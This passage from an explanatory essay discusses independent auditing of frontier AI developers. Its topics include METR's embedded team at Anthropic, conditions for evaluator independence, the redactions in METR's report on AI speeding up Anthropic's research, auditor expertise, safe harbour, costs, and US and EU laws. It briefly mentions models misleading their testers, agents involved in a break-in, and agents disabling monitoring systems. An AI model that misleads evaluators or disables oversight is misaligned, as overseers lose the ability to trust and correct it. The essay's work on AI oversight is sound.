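Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Six days after Amodei's proposal, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions for such arrangements:

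1. The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on its findings.
2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
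4. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if the company dislikes their conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff.

Anthropic has made progress on the second condition, because it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture and Anthropic announced a business partnership in December 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with the first condition. The forum's signatories also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it. Otherwise, a company could admit one friendly evaluator and refuse access to everyone else.

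Some experts doubt that embedding can work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who have a badge and a desk and enjoy Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

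The pressure on embedded evaluators is probably real. METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement calls in the pilot, months before its team moved into Anthropic's offices. But evaluators who work from outside can misread the evidence. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in misunderstood an important name on the agents' message board until their third visit. Someone sitting beside OpenAI's engineers could have asked them what it meant. One compromise would be for embedded staff to gather the evidence and for colleagues who have never worked at the company to check the conclusions.

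Chiodo and Edwards also objected to the redactions. Chiodo thought Amodei had "already lost the game in terms of safety" by reserving the right to withhold material. Edwards expected redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's next large assessment showed how much redaction matters. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

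METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A reader who saw only these figures could reasonably think that progress had hardly sped up or that its pace had almost tripled.

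METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted over half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether this affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

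Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since instructions for faster AI research would undermine a call to slow down. But the same information is commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. The redactions might even satisfy the AI Evaluator Forum's third condition, which allows a company to protect critical intellectual property. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

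#### What the private report added

Brinsa also describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that only someone with access to confidential documents could have found. In the public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

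The public statement was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but many readers would have assumed a more reassuring one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because companies tie precautions to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

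An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report and was a much less useful check. The table compares it with METR's two larger assessments.

| | Pilot, February to March | Misalignment review, October | Research assessment, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
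| Companies | Four | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Evidence | Internal models, their reasoning and confidential information | One internal report | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews |
| Company's power over publication | Could withdraw, or redact its own information | Could veto the review | Could redact non-public information |
| Important redactions | None, except where noted | None | Most of the most informative evidence |

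Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it. It removed the most from the research assessment, where evaluators had learned more of its secrets. Deeper access may therefore improve an auditor's judgement but make the published report harder to check.

A body other than the auditor could read the full version. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. It also recommends arbitration when the company and auditor disagree about what to remove. Mowshowitz (2026) backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Setting a fixed date for publishing the missing evidence would also help, because a research method that gives a company an advantage today may be widely known in two years.

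### Who belongs on the team

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't examine work that none of its members understand. For the medicines chatbot, that would mean people who can examine the model's training, the database of drug leaflets, the safety filter and the app. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and he thinks auditors need access to people above all.

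The rule about roles can leave out needed experts. If the company never employed a pharmacist, a team that copied its roles would not include one either, and might miss the methotrexate error as the company did. Auditors should therefore also recruit people who know the field where the system is used. To examine New York's interview-scoring software, they would want a speech specialist as well as engineers.

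Few organisations have all these people. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor subcontract specialists, for example in biological weapons or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole audit. A large accounting firm could also partner with a small AI research group. The firm would know how to examine decisions and records, and the researchers would know how a model can mislead its testers. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

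Auditors need to be both expert and independent, but many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies and own shares in them. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the company could still do a narrow technical job under the lead auditor's supervision. That seems sensible, provided the lead auditor understands the work well enough to notice if the former employee is too lenient.

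The team also needs freedom to change its plans. The Hugging Face investigation's agreement with OpenAI ruled out examining how training had caused the agents' behaviour, even if that proved relevant. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should be able to choose their own measures and follow up problems they discover. It also supports pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the criteria afterwards.

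Auditors can answer questions chosen in advance and also investigate unexpected patterns, if they report the two kinds of finding separately. The radiologist in Adelaide noticed that several of the hip-fracture detector's errors involved abnormal bones, a pattern that then needed to be confirmed on new patients. An audit limited to questions chosen in advance would have missed the pattern.

### Keeping the company's secrets and the auditor's tests

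An auditor who works for several AI companies is an attractive target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and in a second incident that year they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but future attackers may be more skilled.

Some precautions are simple. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Auditors can also work at the company's offices or on computers the company monitors. Companies considering a merger do something similar when they let a "clean team" read sensitive documents but keep its members out of related business decisions.

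Having auditors work on the company's computers protects the company's secrets but can expose the auditors' test questions, which the company could then use to train its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments that stop each side from seeing what it shouldn't. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this using isolated areas inside Nvidia chips, called secure enclaves. The trials covered only small systems that Anthropic did not use in its products, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work for a frontier model.

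Under the proposal, companies would also promise not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them without permission. Auditors could hide distinctive text among the questions, then test whether later models recognise it.

Under the proposal, auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company still refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. For example, if the chatbot's developer withheld its incident log, the auditor could report that it was unable to rule out serious incidents, instead of omitting the subject. Companies would then have less reason to refuse access, although one with something very damaging to hide might still do so.

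### Protection for researchers without an invitation

Many useful tests need no special access, but companies' terms of service often discourage them. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous advice may look like a malicious user. The company could suspend the researcher's account or sue the researcher.

*Frontier AI Auditing* supports a safe harbour for researchers who test in good faith, disclose flaws responsibly, and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. It would protect them from lawsuits and account suspensions over that work. Companies could promise this on their websites without waiting for a new law, and could name a channel for reports, as software companies already do for security flaws. Such promises would make Longpre and Appel's proposed coordination centre more useful, because researchers are unlikely to report a flaw if the report could get them sued.

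A company might sue an auditor under contract if an unfavorable report lowers its share price, and the damages could far exceed a small auditor's fee. That risk might lead auditors to avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need auditing. Complete immunity would protect careless auditors too, so the proposal would limit protection to those who followed established good practice. It also warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

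### Cost and the supply of experts

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a level 1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The estimates are rough, and nobody has yet carried out a level 3 or 4 audit.

These are small sums for the companies involved, and donors could also pay for a good number of audits. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would cover about 70 level 2 audits at $1 million each, although METR also has to pay for research.

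Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. Answering one question about one company took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing three subjects for each developer: its models' alignment, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. If each took as long, covering all three twice a year at four companies would take 660 person-weeks, or the full-time work of about 14 specialists. That number seems manageable, though it excludes work on biological weapons, computer security and everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

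Universities have many people with some of the necessary skills. The proposal includes training and accrediting academic researchers, including graduate students, to do technical work under an experienced auditor. This could increase the supply of auditors fairly quickly, but some of the students will hope for jobs at the companies they examine.

Cotra thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because AI companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. More auditors wouldn't solve this. A company that wants a meaningful audit could start by making more precise claims, for example that none of its agents can disable its monitoring system without triggering an alarm.

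### What laws require

Frontier developers have mostly let auditors in voluntarily. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge is useful, but a company can interpret it in its own favor.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer can skip this if its model is as safe as an existing one that has been through the full risk assessment, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. A shortage of experts can therefore exempt developers from outside testing. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI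 Act. The code focuses on testing models, so a developer could follow it without letting anyone examine the company as a whole.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires disclosure instead. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new frontier model, state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that none were involved.

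SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Embedded evaluators probably don't qualify, because they work for an outside organization such as METR. Extending the protection to them would be a simple way for California to meet part of the AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents instead of 15 days. If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 23 July rather than 4 August. As signed, the act does not require an independent audit either, and its main duties begin in January 2027.

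A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Government testers would not need a company's invitation, but they would have to hire from the same small group of experts. In September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, where METR's president, Chris Painter, argued that policymakers need reliable information about how AI systems have behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

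*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The body would set standards, repeat some audits with the same access as the original auditors, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. The repeated audits would serve much the same purpose as Gujarat's backchecks.

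Lawmakers should probably begin by requiring level 2 audits of the few most advanced developers and giving a regulator the unredacted reports. With the text that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, for example, a regulator could judge whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion. A broader requirement might do harm if there weren't yet enough qualified auditors. According to the proposal, demanding the impossible encourages people to cut corners, and the easiest thing to cut would be the weeks that specialists spend looking for faults nobody has listed.
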